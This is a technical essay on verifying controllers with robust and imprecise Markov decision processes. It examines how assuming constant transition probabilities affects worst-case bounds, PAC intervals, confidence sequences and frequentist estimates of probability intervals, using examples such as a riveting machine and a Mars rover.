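The drop from 0.75 to 0 has a different cause, namely that nature sees the current action. Suilen and colleagues give an example in which this alone lowers the controller's expected reward from 75 to 55. A set that is rectangular across state-action pairs has much the same effect as letting nature see the press, because it allows "left fails" and "right fails" together. Neither button would then work, even if the law were constant. Learning can help only if the model records that one of the two buttons works.

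A constant world and a controller that remembers its first try don't always improve the guarantee. Suppose the left button works at each try with a constant but unknown probability $\lambda$, and the right button works whenever the left one doesn't. Pressing left and then right fails with probability $(1-\lambda)\lambda$, which is 0.25 in the worst case, so the guarantee is back to 0.75. Allowing every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 has made the set convex. In their survey, Suilen and colleagues report that for discounted rewards and convex sets that are rectangular across states, some policy without memory is already optimal against a constant law. Learning may still help in most of the worlds that such a set allows, but it doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee.

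The original panel is a multi-environment Markov decision process, a finite list of ordinary decision processes with the same states, actions and rewards but different transition laws. Nature picks one process at the start and keeps it. Roboticists use such models when a robot may be in any of several known kinds of world. The list is not convex and usually not rectangular, so the best policy may need both memory and randomness.

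The identity of the environment is in effect a hidden state for the controller of such a model. Suilen and colleagues describe how to turn the model into a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the controller receives observations but never sees the full state. The modeller combines separate copies of all the environments and hides from the controller which copy it is in.

Hidden states also weaken the agreement results when the transition probabilities themselves are imprecise. Bovy, Suilen, Junges and Jansen showed in 2024 that fixed and changing probabilities can give different optimal values in partially observable models, even if the set is rectangular across state-action pairs. This fits the panel: a controller that can't see the state must base its actions on past observations, so its policy has memory and the agreement for stationary policies no longer covers it.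 Suilen and colleagues also cite an earlier result that the values coincide for discounted rewards if nature must play without memory. Whether a verifier can ignore constancy in a partially observable model therefore depends on what else it assumes about nature. According to the survey, papers mostly leave such assumptions unstated.

### The cost of holding the world fixed

Even when assuming constancy would tighten a bound, the tighter bound may be hard to compute. Suilen and colleagues summarise results by Wiesemann and co-workers for discounted rewards and a constant law. The table shows the complexity of finding a given policy's worst-case value. "NP-hard" means that no method can do this in polynomial time for every model unless P equals NP.

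| Set of laws | Convex: type of policy that suffices | Convex: cost | Not convex: type of policy that suffices | Not convex: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular across state-action pairs | no memory, deterministic | polynomial | no memory, deterministic | NP-hard |
| Rectangular across states | no memory, randomised | polynomial | memory, randomised | NP-hard |
| Not rectangular | memory, randomised | NP-hard | memory, randomised | NP-hard |

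The cases solvable in polynomial time are convex and rectangular, and in these cases a constant law gives no better guarantee than a changing one for discounted rewards. The cases where constancy could help are computationally hard. These classifications describe the hardest models in each class, so small or well-structured models can still be easy. Grand-Clément and colleagues mention a medical application in which researchers compared the worst-case costs of two existing guidelines for colorectal cancer screening. The researchers only had to evaluate these two policies, without searching for the best one.

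A finite list of environments makes that kind of check simple. Given a controller with finite memory, the verifier can run the usual calculation once for each environment and take the worst result. For the panel, this means checking "left, then right" in a world where the left button works and in a world where the right one does. Finding a good controller is harder. With two environments, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some policy reaches a goal with probability one. With an arbitrary number of environments, Suilen and colleagues report that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For partially observable models in general it is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it needs exponential time on some models. Knowing that the hidden part of the state never changes appears to make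 the problem easier, though it is still hard.

Shared parameters make the computation harder in a similar way. Suilen and colleagues describe the related problem of finding parameter values for which every policy meets a specification. For deterministic, memoryless policies, this problem is NP-complete when the number of parameters is fixed. When the number is unlimited, it is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

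Zouitine and colleagues try to avoid some of this difficulty by solving a series of ordinary decision processes. They consider cases such as an aircraft whose unknown mass or geometry stays fixed throughout an episode. Their method, Incremental Worst-Case Search, keeps a list of transition laws and computes the best achievable value under each. For every state and action, it takes the smallest of these values, and its policy chooses the action for which that minimum is largest. It then searches the full set for the law that is worst for this policy, adds that law to the list, and repeats. The method was competitive with the best existing methods on standard reinforcement learning benchmarks.

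The authors consider only stationary policies, so for a rectangular set the worst constant law is also the worst case when the law may change. They note that without this restriction the best policy for a constant world may need to change its behaviour over time, and that finding it is NP-hard. The more pressing problem for a verifier is that the method can overstate what the policy guarantees. Each new law can only lower the estimated value, so the estimate is too high if the list lacks the worst law, and the authors acknowledge that the search can stop too early. If the model is finite and the set is convex and rectangular, a verifier can take the policy from such a search and bound its performance separately with the backward calculation.

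## How does estimating probabilities from data depend on their being constant?

The calculations so far showed what nature could do with given intervals. In a learned world model, the intervals come from counts, and a verifier who adds up counts has usually assumed that the probabilities are constant before choosing any semantics.

### From counts to a bound

Suppose an engineer uses the riveting machine $N$ times and sees $k$ faults. The natural estimate of the fault probability $p$ is the frequency $\hat p=k/N$. A verifier needs a margin around this estimate because the true probability may be higher. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) compared policies computed from single estimates with policies computed from intervals. Policies computed from single estimates often performed worse than predicted, while those computed from intervals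 usually performed at least as well as their worst-case predictions.

Hoeffding's inequality supplies the margin. If the uses are independent and each has fault probability $p$, then for any $h>0$

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge h\big)\le 2e^{-2Nh^2}.$$

The engineer picks an acceptable error probability $\gamma$, sets the right-hand side equal to it and solves for the half-width:

$$h=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2N}}.$$

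The interval from $\hat p-h$ to $\hat p+h$ contains $p$ with probability at least $1-\gamma$ and is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") interval. The probability refers to the sampling. If many engineers repeated the experiment, at most about a fraction $\gamma$ of their intervals would miss $p$. With $N=1{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the half-width $h$ is about 0.051. For a machine that faulted in 10 of its first 20 uses, $\gamma=0.05$ gives a half-width of about 0.30 and an interval from about 0.2 to 0.8.

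A world model has many transitions, and each interval has its own chance of missing. The chance that at least one of them misses is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so the modeller can keep the total error below $\delta$ by dividing it among the transitions. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, set $\gamma=\delta/|S\times A\times S|$, where the denominator counts every combination of state, action and next state. With 10,000 such combinations and $\delta=0.01$, each interval gets an error probability of one in a million. At 1,000 samples the half-width then rises from 0.051 to 0.085, a modest increase because $\gamma$ enters only through a logarithm. (The formula that Suilen and colleagues print divides the half-width by the number of transitions instead of dividing the error, which would make the intervals narrower as the model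 grows. It is the error that has to be divided.)

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every interval contains its true probability. When this happens, the true law is among those the intervals allow, so the verifier's bound on harm holds for the real system.

Hoeffding's inequality is simple, but its bounds are loose when events are rare. If the machine never faults in 1,000 uses, the inequality gives an upper limit of 0.051 on the fault probability at $\gamma=0.01$. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution of the fault count, gives 0.0053. For a state and action with no samples, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker use the interval from 0 to 1.

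### Where constancy enters

The log of a running system is one long path, not a set of separate experiments. Suilen, Parker and colleagues use the Markov property to count each visit to a state as a fresh trial. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the visits to a state and action as independent draws from one distribution. This requires the distribution to be the same at every visit, which the Markov property alone does not guarantee.

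Hoeffding's theorem itself doesn't need the same law at every visit. Suilen and colleagues write that it assumes samples from a fixed distribution, but it also holds for independent draws with different probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$. The interval then covers their average,

$$\bar p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i.$$

A version of the theorem for dependent draws, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, gives the same half-width even when each probability depends on earlier outcomes. In that case, $\bar p$ is the average of the probabilities that the machine had along the path it took. The interval for $\bar p$ is therefore valid under all three semantics. The verifier assumes constancy only when treating this interval for the average over past uses as an interval for the probability at the next use.

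Suppose the fault probability alternates between 0.1 and 0.3 from one use to the next. After 1,000 uses, the frequency is close to 0.2 and the 99% interval is about [0.15, 0.25], which contains neither 0.1 nor 0.3. More data only narrow the interval around 0.2. A certificate that the next use has at most a 0.25 chance of a fault is wrong at every second use, when the chance is 0.3.

How much this matters depends on the question. If the machine keeps alternating in service, the long-run number of faults per use is 0.2, and the interval correctly contains that value. Suilen, Parker and colleagues have a harsher case in mind when they write that PAC guarantees "lose all meaning" if the distribution changes. Their test environment swaps its transition probabilities partway through, so the average over past visits describes neither the current probabilities nor the later ones.

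For other questions, the average is misleading even when the pattern persists. Suppose the fault probability is 0.1 all morning and 0.3 all afternoon, with equally many brackets made in each, and the harmful event is two faults in the same bracket. Its probability is 0.01 in the morning and 0.09 in the afternoon, or 0.05 for a bracket picked at random. After 1,000 uses, an upper limit of 0.251 on $p$, assumed constant, gives a bound of $0.251^2\approx0.063$, which is above the average of 0.05 but below the afternoon's 0.09. After 100,000 uses, the upper limit falls to 0.205 and the bound to 0.042, which is below the average too.

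### Learned as constant, solved as changing

Nilim and El Ghaoui openly combined confidence sets that assume fixed probabilities with a game in which nature may vary those probabilities. Others now do the same with less comment. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, estimate intervals for one unknown decision process and then let an "environment policy" select a distribution from them at each step. Bahmani and colleagues let nature respond to the entire path, and they give learning from finite data as a typical source of their intervals.

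This combination is safe when the true law is constant, though sometimes too cautious. When the law changes, the game against nature covers only changes that keep the probabilities within their intervals. The width of those intervals depends on how many samples the engineer took, not on how far the probability moves.

The riveting machine shows the protection disappearing. Suppose it faults in exactly half of its recorded uses, so that the interval runs from $0.5-h$ to $0.5+h$. The upper bound on exactly one fault in two uses is 0.5 for fixed probabilities, $0.5+2h^2$ for time-varying ones and $0.5+h$ for history-dependent ones. With 95% intervals:

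| Recorded uses | Interval | Fixed | Time-varying | History-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | [0.20, 0.80] | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 200 | [0.40, 0.60] | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 2,000 | [0.47, 0.53] | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 20,000 | [0.49, 0.51] | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Suppose that a mechanic adjusts the machine after every fault, which lowers the probability of a fault on the next use to 0.2. After every success the mechanic leaves it alone, and the probability rises to 0.8. In the long run the machine faults in half of its uses, so its records lead to the intervals in the table. But each use has a 0.8 chance of turning out differently from the one before, so the probability of exactly one fault in two uses is always 0.80. The history-dependent bound after 20 uses is high enough to include this value. After 2,000 uses the bound is 0.53, which is too low, so even the most cautious of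 the three semantics gives the verifier a false assurance.

To protect against changes in the probabilities, a verifier must therefore base the interval's width on something other than sampling error, such as an engineering tolerance or a method that learns a set of probabilities instead of a single number.

### Exchangeability, the Bayesian form of the assumption

Constancy sounds like a claim about the machine. Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that it can also be a judgement about the order of the data. A person regards a sequence of outcomes as exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability, so that only the number of faults matters. De Finetti's theorem states that if this holds for sequences of every length, there is a distribution $\mu$ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that any particular sequence of $n$ outcomes with $k$ faults has probability

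$$\int_0^1\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\mu(\theta).$$

This formula describes a machine with one unknown fault probability $\theta$, about which the person has prior beliefs $\mu$. Someone who judges the outcomes exchangeable, meaning that their order is irrelevant, must reason as if such a constant existed, whether or not they believe in it. This holds even on Walley's reading of credal sets, which doesn't require a true law behind beliefs about the next state.

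The judgement of exchangeability is easier to question than the assumption of a constant probability, because an engineer can ask whether "fault, success, fault, success" is as likely as "fault, fault, success, success". For the machine with the attentive mechanic, if the first use faults with probability 0.5, the first sequence has probability $0.5\times0.8^3=0.256$ and the second has probability $0.5\times0.2\times0.8\times0.2=0.016$. Since these probabilities differ, anyone who knows about the mechanic should reject exchangeability.

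Exchangeability also helps identify which variation matters. If someone secretly tosses a fair coin before every use to set the fault probability to 0.1 or 0.3, the outcomes are independent and each use has a fault probability of 0.2. No record of outcomes could distinguish this machine from one with a constant 0.2, and any bound that is correct for the constant machine is also correct for this one. The machine that alternates between the same two values is different because someone who knows the time of a use can tell which value applies.

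In a world model with several states, the order of states matters, so full exchangeability is too strong an assumption. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved the corresponding theorem for Markov chains in 1980. If a person considers two paths equally probable whenever they start in the same state and contain the same number of each transition, and the process keeps returning to its starting state, then the person's beliefs are a mixture of Markov chains, each with constant transition probabilities. A modeller who reduces a log to a table of transition counts and discards the rest has in effect judged such paths equally probable, since the table no longer shows the order of the transitions.

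Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model keeps exchangeability but replaces the single prior with a whole set of them. The set has one setting, $s$, which works like a number of imaginary observations that could all have been faults or all successes. After $k$ faults in $N$ uses, the probability of a fault at the next use lies between

$$\frac{k}{N+s}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{k+s}{N+s}.$$

For 10 faults in 20 uses and $s=2$, the Dirichlet interval is [0.45, 0.55], far narrower than the PAC interval from 0.2 to 0.8. The Dirichlet interval bounds the probability a cautious person should assign to a fault on the next use, whereas the PAC interval must contain the unknown constant probability in 95% of experiments. A verifier who uses the Dirichlet interval in a calculation that needs the PAC interval will understate the risk.

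The Bayesian intervals that Suilen and colleagues use similarly start from a prior interval and a range of strengths, again measured in imaginary observations. With a prior from nearly 0 to nearly 1 and strengths from 5 to 10, 10 faults in 20 uses give about [0.33, 0.67]. These intervals converge to the true probability if it is constant, and they can also adapt to change if the strength is capped. In the experiments, they led to an optimal policy sooner than the other methods, but they have no PAC guarantee.

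### A new law, or the same law in unfamiliar states

A system can start to behave differently from its records even though no transition probability has changed. Suppose the riveting machine had 50 faults in 1,000 logged uses at low speed and 6 faults in 20 logged uses at full speed. The 99% intervals for the fault probabilities are about [0, 0.10] and [0, 0.66], respectively. If a new operator then runs the machine at full speed all day, the factory's fault rate may jump from 5% to 30%, even though the fault probability at each speed is the same as before.

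The certificate remains valid despite this. The bound for the new operator's policy uses the full-speed interval, and its limit of 0.66 is true but nearly useless. In their work on factored models, Schnitzer and colleagues point out that their guarantee holds however the samples were collected, and they allow every possible distribution where there are no samples. Rarely visited states therefore make the bounds wide without making them false.

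If instead a hot summer raises the low-speed fault probability from 0.05 to 0.20, the interval [0, 0.10] is wrong but looks just as precise. More samples of full-speed use would solve the new operator's problem, but in the hot summer the engineer has to discard or discount old samples that were valid when collected.

The distinction between a change in use and a change in the law depends on what the model records. If the log omits speed, the data are 56 faults in 1,020 uses, which give an upper limit of about 0.11 on the fault probability, and a switch to full speed invalidates the certificate just as a change in the law would. The same can happen when a modeller divides a continuous space into regions, which Bahmani and colleagues describe as the usual way to build an interval model from data. A drone under a new policy may enter a region near its windy edge where it used to cross the sheltered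 middle. The probability of moving from that region to the next then changes even though the physics doesn't. An interval that allows only for sampling error doesn't cover this change, but a known limit on how fast the dynamics vary from point to point can be used to widen it enough.

Transitions that have never occurred require a separate assumption. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues illustrate this with repeated coin tosses. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has a nonzero probability on each toss and 0 otherwise, and no finite run of tails can show which is the case. A guarantee over an unlimited time therefore requires the modeller to know which transitions are possible, or to know a lower limit on every nonzero probability. That knowledge must also stay true. If wear makes a previously impossible transition possible, a model that fixed its list of transitions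 in advance can't account for the change by widening an interval, because it has no interval for that transition.

### Pooling data across states

A modeller who assumes the probabilities are constant can pool samples from repeated visits to one state. If the same physical quantity sets the probabilities in many states, the modeller can also use samples from all of them to estimate that quantity.

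Suppose a drone course has 100 gates and a log records 100 passes through each. Separate intervals for the chance of a west gust at each gate, sharing a total error probability of 0.01, have a half-width of about 0.22. If the chance is the same at every gate, the modeller can pool the 10,000 observations into one interval with a half-width of 0.016. This pooled interval relies on the gates being alike. If 99 gates have a probability of 0.2 and one exposed gate has 0.5, the pooled interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.22, which is far too low for the exposed gate. That gate's separate interval would have been about [0.28, 0.72].

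This kind of pooling, called parameter tying, works only when two transitions have exactly the same probability. In *Robust Parameter Learning*, Schnitzer and colleagues also use relations between different probabilities. Their example is a Mars rover that receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command arrives is $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the unknown reliabilities and the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ are known for each position. An interval $[l,u]$ for this chance at one position confines the reliabilities to a band, $l\le v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2\le u$. The true pair must lie in the bands for all positions, and the intersection of these bands can be small even if each band is wide.

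The resulting set of laws isn't rectangular, which makes the exact worst case hard to compute. The method therefore finds the smallest and largest value of each probability over the intersection and uses these narrower intervals in the usual backward calculation. That calculation again allows reliability to differ between states, so it loses the shared structure but keeps the improved estimates. Sharing therefore helps here before any optimisation begins, whereas for the drone with two gates it helped only if the verifier optimised over the shared parameter.

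With 100,000 sampled runs and 99.9% confidence, the bounds on a fixed policy's expected reward in one betting game narrowed from [14.4, 65.3] to [25.8, 28.7]. In one version of the rover problem, the bounds on the probability of success narrowed from [0, 0.797] to [0.488, 0.515]. The wider intervals already included parameter tying, so the narrowing comes from the relations between different probabilities.

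The factored models in the 2025 paper get a similar benefit from independence between components. In a network where a computer's chance of failing depends only on its neighbours, the modeller can pool data from every state in which those neighbours are in the same condition. In an aircraft benchmark, 60,000 runs gave a factored model the same guarantee that an unfactored model needed a million runs to reach.

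All of this relies on quantities that, in Schnitzer and colleagues' words, "remain fixed and affect multiple transitions". If one satellite degrades while the rover is driving, the bands from early and late positions describe different reliabilities and may have no point in common. When the assumed structure is correct, an empty intersection has probability at most $\delta$, so it counts as evidence against the model, and the method falls back on the separate intervals. This is sound if the modeller had the wrong weights, but it doesn't help if the reliabilities changed over time, because each separate interval may then cover only an average. The bands can still intersect after a change, in a small region that contains neither the old reliabilities nor the new ones.

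### Checking while the data come in

Engineers rarely fix the number of samples in advance. More often, they compute the intervals, find the bound too loose, and collect more data until the bound is good enough. This breaks the PAC guarantee even when the transition probabilities are constant. Two checks with an error probability of 1% each can have a 2% chance that at least one is wrong, and stopping at the first satisfactory result favours errors that happen to make the bound look good. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for standard intervals with a small enough error probability, some transition probabilities are certain to fall outside their interval at some point if the checks never end. They report that most earlier papers on this kind of checking, including *Robust Anytime Learning*, allow the full error probability at every check, which invalidates their proofs.

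One remedy is to spend half of the allowance at the first check, a quarter at the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds $\delta$. A more efficient one is a confidence sequence, a series of sets $C_1,C_2,\dots$ with

$$\Pr\big(p\in C_t\ \text{for every}\ t\big)\ge1-\delta.$$

The engineer may look after every sample and stop whenever the result is good enough.

One construction works like a bet. For each candidate value $q$, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that $q$ is wrong. Before each use, the gambler predicts a fault probability $m$ from the earlier uses. A fault multiplies the money by $m/q$ and a success multiplies it by $(1-m)/(1-q)$. If $q$ is the true probability, the expected factor is

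$$q\cdot\frac{m}{q}+(1-q)\cdot\frac{1-m}{1-q}=1,$$

so the game is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The engineer discards each $q$ against which the gambler has become that rich, and the remaining values form the confidence set.

Kueffner and colleagues extend this idea to whole distributions over next states. For each model, they compared the number of samples each method needed with the fewest any method needed. Their best variant needed 1.3 times as many on average, and the one earlier method they consider sound needed 50 times as many.

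The saving comes from using every past sample as evidence about the same number, so the method relies on that number staying constant. The game is fair only if $q$ is the fault probability at every use. Suppose a machine's fault probability is 0.1 for its first 1,000 uses and wear raises it to 0.3 after that. The gambler will usually have ruled out 0.3 within the first hundred or so uses, so the set excludes the true value once the probability changes. It will continue to do so if the engineer discards values permanently. The paper leaves changing probabilities to future work.

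### When each environment has its own law

A manufacturer that sells many riveting machines can't assume they all have the same fault probability. It could pool 1,000 uses from each of 250 machines and get a 99% interval with a half-width of 0.003, but that interval would be for the average fault probability of the 250 machines and might not contain the fault probability of any one of them.

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, assume that environments are drawn independently from one fixed, unknown distribution, though their transition laws, rewards and goals may differ. The engineer runs a finished policy many times in each of $n$ sampled environments and computes a lower confidence bound on its expected performance in each. The number of these bounds that fall below a required level $B$ determines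 $\varepsilon$. With confidence $1-\delta$, the policy reaches level $B$ in a new environment with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

The reasoning is simplest if the engineer knows the performance in each environment exactly and all 250 meet the requirement. A policy that failed in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of environments would pass all 250 with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{250}$. This drops below 0.01 once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.018, so with 99% confidence the policy fails in at most 1.8% of environments. The full theorem gives somewhat weaker bounds, because it also allows for errors in the estimates for individual environments.

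The tests included a grid world with a randomly drawn chance of slipping and simulated walking robots of varying mass and size. All the certified bounds held when compared with estimates from ten million runs per environment, and were close to those estimates. Because the method evaluates whole runs, it doesn't have to divide its error among thousands of transitions, and it gave tighter bounds than an earlier interval-based method on the same data.

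Extra runs can't make up for having too few environments. A thousand more uses of one machine improve the estimate for that machine but don't show how much machines differ. Similarly, if the first riveting machine's fault probability depends on the weather and its 20 uses all took place on two days, those uses provide a sample of only two days.

This approach still assumes constancy, but now of the distribution of environments, which must be the same in testing and in use. Each environment must also keep its own law while the engineer tests it. For example, tests in customers' workshops in spring do not sample the conditions the machines will meet in August. The researchers leave to future work the case where the distribution is different in deployment, such as when a robot trained in simulation moves to the real world.

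## Can bounds be learned when no single probability stays constant?

A guarantee across many machines doesn't require them to share one fault probability, but it does require them to be drawn from a fixed distribution. A weaker assumption is that the fault probability always stays within a fixed interval $[a,b]$. Within that interval, it may change in any way from one use to the next, including in response to what the system does.

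The time-varying and history-dependent semantics already contain this constant-set assumption, because the credal set $\mathcal{T}_x$ depends on the state but not on the time. However, they don't specify how to obtain the interval. So far it has come from a manufacturer's tolerance or from counts that treat the probability as constant. If the probability changes, a verifier who wants to learn the interval from data needs another way to find $a$ and $b$. This is difficult because a log records only whether each use produced a fault or a success, and the probability may have changed by the next use.

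### Identical and indistinguishable experiments

In *IID*, the economists Epstein and Schneider (2003) consider someone who tosses a series of coins one after another. The person knows that the coins are unrelated and has the same information about each, perhaps very little. A standard Bayesian model gives every toss the same probability of heads, so the person is certain before the first toss that the frequency of heads will converge. This certainty makes sense if the coins are identical. But having the same information about each coin supports only the weaker judgement that they are indistinguishable, which means that the person has no reason to treat them differently, even though they may differ.

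These judgements lead to different bets. Suppose the probability of heads lies between ⅓ and ⅔, and the person values a bet at its lowest expected payoff. If the coins may differ, a bet that pays 1 for heads followed by tails is worth $\tfrac13\times\tfrac13=\tfrac19$, as is the same bet on tails followed by heads. Splitting the stake, so that either order pays ½, is worth more, at $\tfrac29$, because the probabilities that make one order least likely make the other more likely. If the coins are identical, both orders have the same chance $p(1-p)$ for every possible $p$, so all three bets are worth $\tfrac29$ and splitting gains nothing. Epstein and Schneider therefore treat a preference for splitting as the sign that someone regards the coins as indistinguishable but not identical.

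Their model uses the same credal set at every toss and lets the probability depend on earlier tosses, so it is history-dependent in the sense used here. They prove a law of large numbers for it. If $k_n$ is the number of heads in the first $n$ tosses, then under every process in the model, with probability 1,

$$a\le\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{k_n}{n}\le\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac{k_n}{n}\le b.$$

The two middle terms are the lowest and highest values to which the frequency keeps returning. The frequency converges only if they are equal, which the theorem doesn't imply. No interval narrower than $[a, b]$ is certain to contain the frequency in the long run, because every toss could have probability $a$, or every toss could have probability $b$.

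This theorem bounds the frequency given a known interval, but to learn, the verifier must infer the interval from a known frequency. If a machine faults in half of its uses in the long run, the interval must contain 0.5, but it could be 0.5 alone, [0.2, 0.8] or [0, 1].

Some parts of a changing environment can still be learned. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) describes an urn with five balls, each black or white. A coin toss at the start decides the colour of one of them, the coin ball. The other four include at least one ball of each colour. If the urn never changes and someone keeps drawing a ball and putting it back, the frequency of black eventually reveals the urn's contents. In a harder version, the coin ball stays, but a new administrator replaces the other four before every draw. The administrators don't know what happened earlier, and they only have to include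 both colours.

The chance of drawing black from the changing urn lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The range is [0.4, 0.8] if the coin ball is black and [0.2, 0.6] if it is white. A long-run frequency of 0.5 is therefore compatible with either colour, but a frequency of 0.7 shows that the coin ball is black and narrows the interval for the next draw to [0.4, 0.8]. Further draws can't safely narrow that interval, since the next administrator may do something new.

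Epstein and Schneider expect this to affect bets even after one draw. Someone who has seen one black ball from each urn should prefer to bet on another black ball from the unchanging urn, because its first draw is better evidence about its second. In their model, people can learn whatever they regard as constant, but ambiguity about the rest may never disappear. The remaining width of 0.4 comes from the administrators' rule, which the person knew from the start, so the draws only help to choose between [0.4, 0.8] and [0.2, 0.6]. A verifier who knows no such rule must look for the range itself in the data.

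### Frequencies that never settle

If the fault probability moves within an interval, the frequency of faults may keep moving too, and its fluctuations might reveal the interval's width. Walley and Fine (1982), in *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability*, developed this idea for unlinked repetitions of an experiment with interval-valued probabilities. They found that their models favour unstable frequencies. They also generalised Bernoulli's theorem, the original law of large numbers, and concluded that the result gives "some justification" for estimating the interval from the fluctuations. On this view, the interval describes the physical source of the data, not anyone's beliefs about it.

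Unstable frequencies have been reported in real data. *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) cites work by Gorban in which some measured frequencies fail to settle even over very long observation periods, as well as similar findings in climate science.

Fierens and Fine (2001), in *Towards a Frequentist Interpretation of Sets of Measures*, proposed a procedure for estimating the set of distributions. They take the whole set to describe the source, rejecting the usual reading in which one unknown member is the true distribution. On their account, the running frequency in a typical record keeps coming close to every member of the set. To estimate the set, they discard the start of the record, where small counts make the frequency fluctuate, and take the smallest convex set that contains the remaining running frequencies. For a machine with two outcomes,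 this is the interval from the lowest running frequency to the highest. They generated artificial records of several thousand outcomes to show what such data would look like, and applied the method to the vowels in a stream of Internet messages.

A running frequency moves slowly, though, because it averages over the entire past. Suppose the riveting machine's fault probability can be anywhere in [0.2, 0.8], and the machine has faulted in 40% of its first 1,000 uses. Raising the frequency to 0.6 takes about 1,000 more uses at a fault probability of 0.8, since $(400+800)/2{,}000=0.6$. Bringing it back to 0.4 takes 2,000 uses at 0.2, and the next rise takes 4,000 at 0.8. After ten such swings, the record exceeds a million uses. Fierens and Fine show that the waiting times for swings between two given frequencies always grow at least exponentially. They also point out that a source observed for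 a very long time is likely to age or otherwise change, so the method needs records that are long but not too long.

The running frequency can also swing much less than the probability does. Fröhlich and Williamson discuss an example by Cozman and Chrisman that can be adapted to the riveting machine. Each use is numbered in binary, and the fault probability is 0.2 if the second digit from the left is 0 and 0.8 if it is 1. The probability is then 0.2 for uses 1,024 to 1,535, 0.8 for uses 1,536 to 2,047, 0.2 for the next 1,024 uses, and so on. The running frequency swings between about 0.4 and 0.5 forever, so the estimated interval is [0.4, 0.5], although the fault probability is never in that interval. A verifier who used this interval would conclude that the probability of two faults in the same bracket is at most 0.25, but it is 0.64 whenever the fault probability is 0.8.

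Fröhlich and Williamson work out how much the swings in the running frequency can differ from the range of the underlying probabilities. They consider independent trials whose probabilities follow a schedule fixed in advance, with every value taken from a set $\mathcal{M}$. Suppose each trial has two possible outcomes, and let $[a,b]$ be the smallest closed interval containing $\mathcal{M}$. Depending on the schedule, the values that the running frequency keeps returning to can form any closed interval within $[a,b]$ or any single point of it, but no other set. This remains true even if the schedule must come arbitrarily close to every value in $\mathcal{M}$ again and again. The long-run swings therefore can't go beyond $[a,b]$, but they can be much narrower or disappear.

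The paper uses the term "aggregate irregularity" for the failure of frequencies to converge. It includes a negative result about the estimator Walley and Fine proposed for this irregularity, but argues that the result doesn't warrant pessimism.

Another result in the paper explains why any finite record is weak evidence about long-run frequencies. Suppose the modeller adds the requirement that the frequency must eventually swing over a particular interval $\mathcal{N}$. This doesn't change the upper and lower probabilities of events that depend only on the first $n$ uses, however large $n$ is. The first $n$ fault probabilities can still be anything in $\mathcal{M}$, because later ones can produce the required swings. A bound on harm within 1,000 uses therefore depends on the range of the fault probability and not on where the frequency would eventually go, so a verifier with that deadline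 doesn't need to estimate the swings.

### Looking at selected uses

Suppose the riveting machine heats up as it works on each bracket and cools before the next, so the first rivet has a fault probability of 0.2 and the second has 0.8. The overall fault frequency converges to 0.5 and shows no sign of this variation, but counting first and second rivets separately gives frequencies close to 0.2 and 0.8.

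*Towards a Chaotic Probability Model for Frequentist Probability* (Fierens and Fine, 2003) took this approach. Its new method estimates the set of distributions from subsequences selected by computable rules, meaning rules that a program can apply. A rule must include or exclude each use before the outcome of that use is available. Fierens, Rêgo and Fine continued this work in 2009. Fröhlich and Williamson explain that a betting argument helped motivate the change. With the binary schedule above, a gambler who knows the schedule can win without limit against someone who offers odds based on the interval [0.4, 0.5].

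Fröhlich and Williamson call it hidden heterogeneity when a subsequence has a different long-run frequency from the whole record. They prove that if uses are selected by their position in the record, the frequencies along the subsequence eventually stay within $[a,b]$ or arbitrarily close to it, so selection can't exaggerate the range in the limit. They also prove that if the schedule keeps coming arbitrarily close to some value, some rule selects a subsequence whose frequency converges to that value. Selection can therefore recover both $a$ and $b$ in principle, if the probability keeps returning arbitrarily close to them.

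The proof derives the rule from the schedule of probabilities by keeping the times when the probability is near the desired value. This is a limitation because anyone who had that schedule would not need to estimate the range.

For a finite log, it is possible to state exactly what a given rule establishes. Suppose a rule fixed in advance selects a set $S$ of $n$ uses, and let $\hat p_S$ be the frequency of faults among them. The average of their true fault probabilities must lie in $[a,b]$, because each of them does. Hoeffding's inequality, in the version for dependent outcomes, puts $\hat p_S$ within a margin $h$ of that average with high probability. When it does,

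$$a\le\hat p_S+h\qquad\text{and}\qquad b\ge\hat p_S-h.$$

Both inequalities limit how narrow the interval can be. With 20,000 uses of the machine that heats up, and a total error probability of 0.01 divided between first and second rivets, $h$ is about 0.017. Frequencies of 0.20 and 0.80 then give an upper bound of 0.22 on $a$ and a lower bound of 0.78 on $b$.

To bound harm safely, a verifier needs an upper bound on $b$. The constant-set assumption and a log can't provide one, because the fault probability may be higher at uses that none of the rules has isolated. They also can't provide the fault probability at any single use, only an average over a group.

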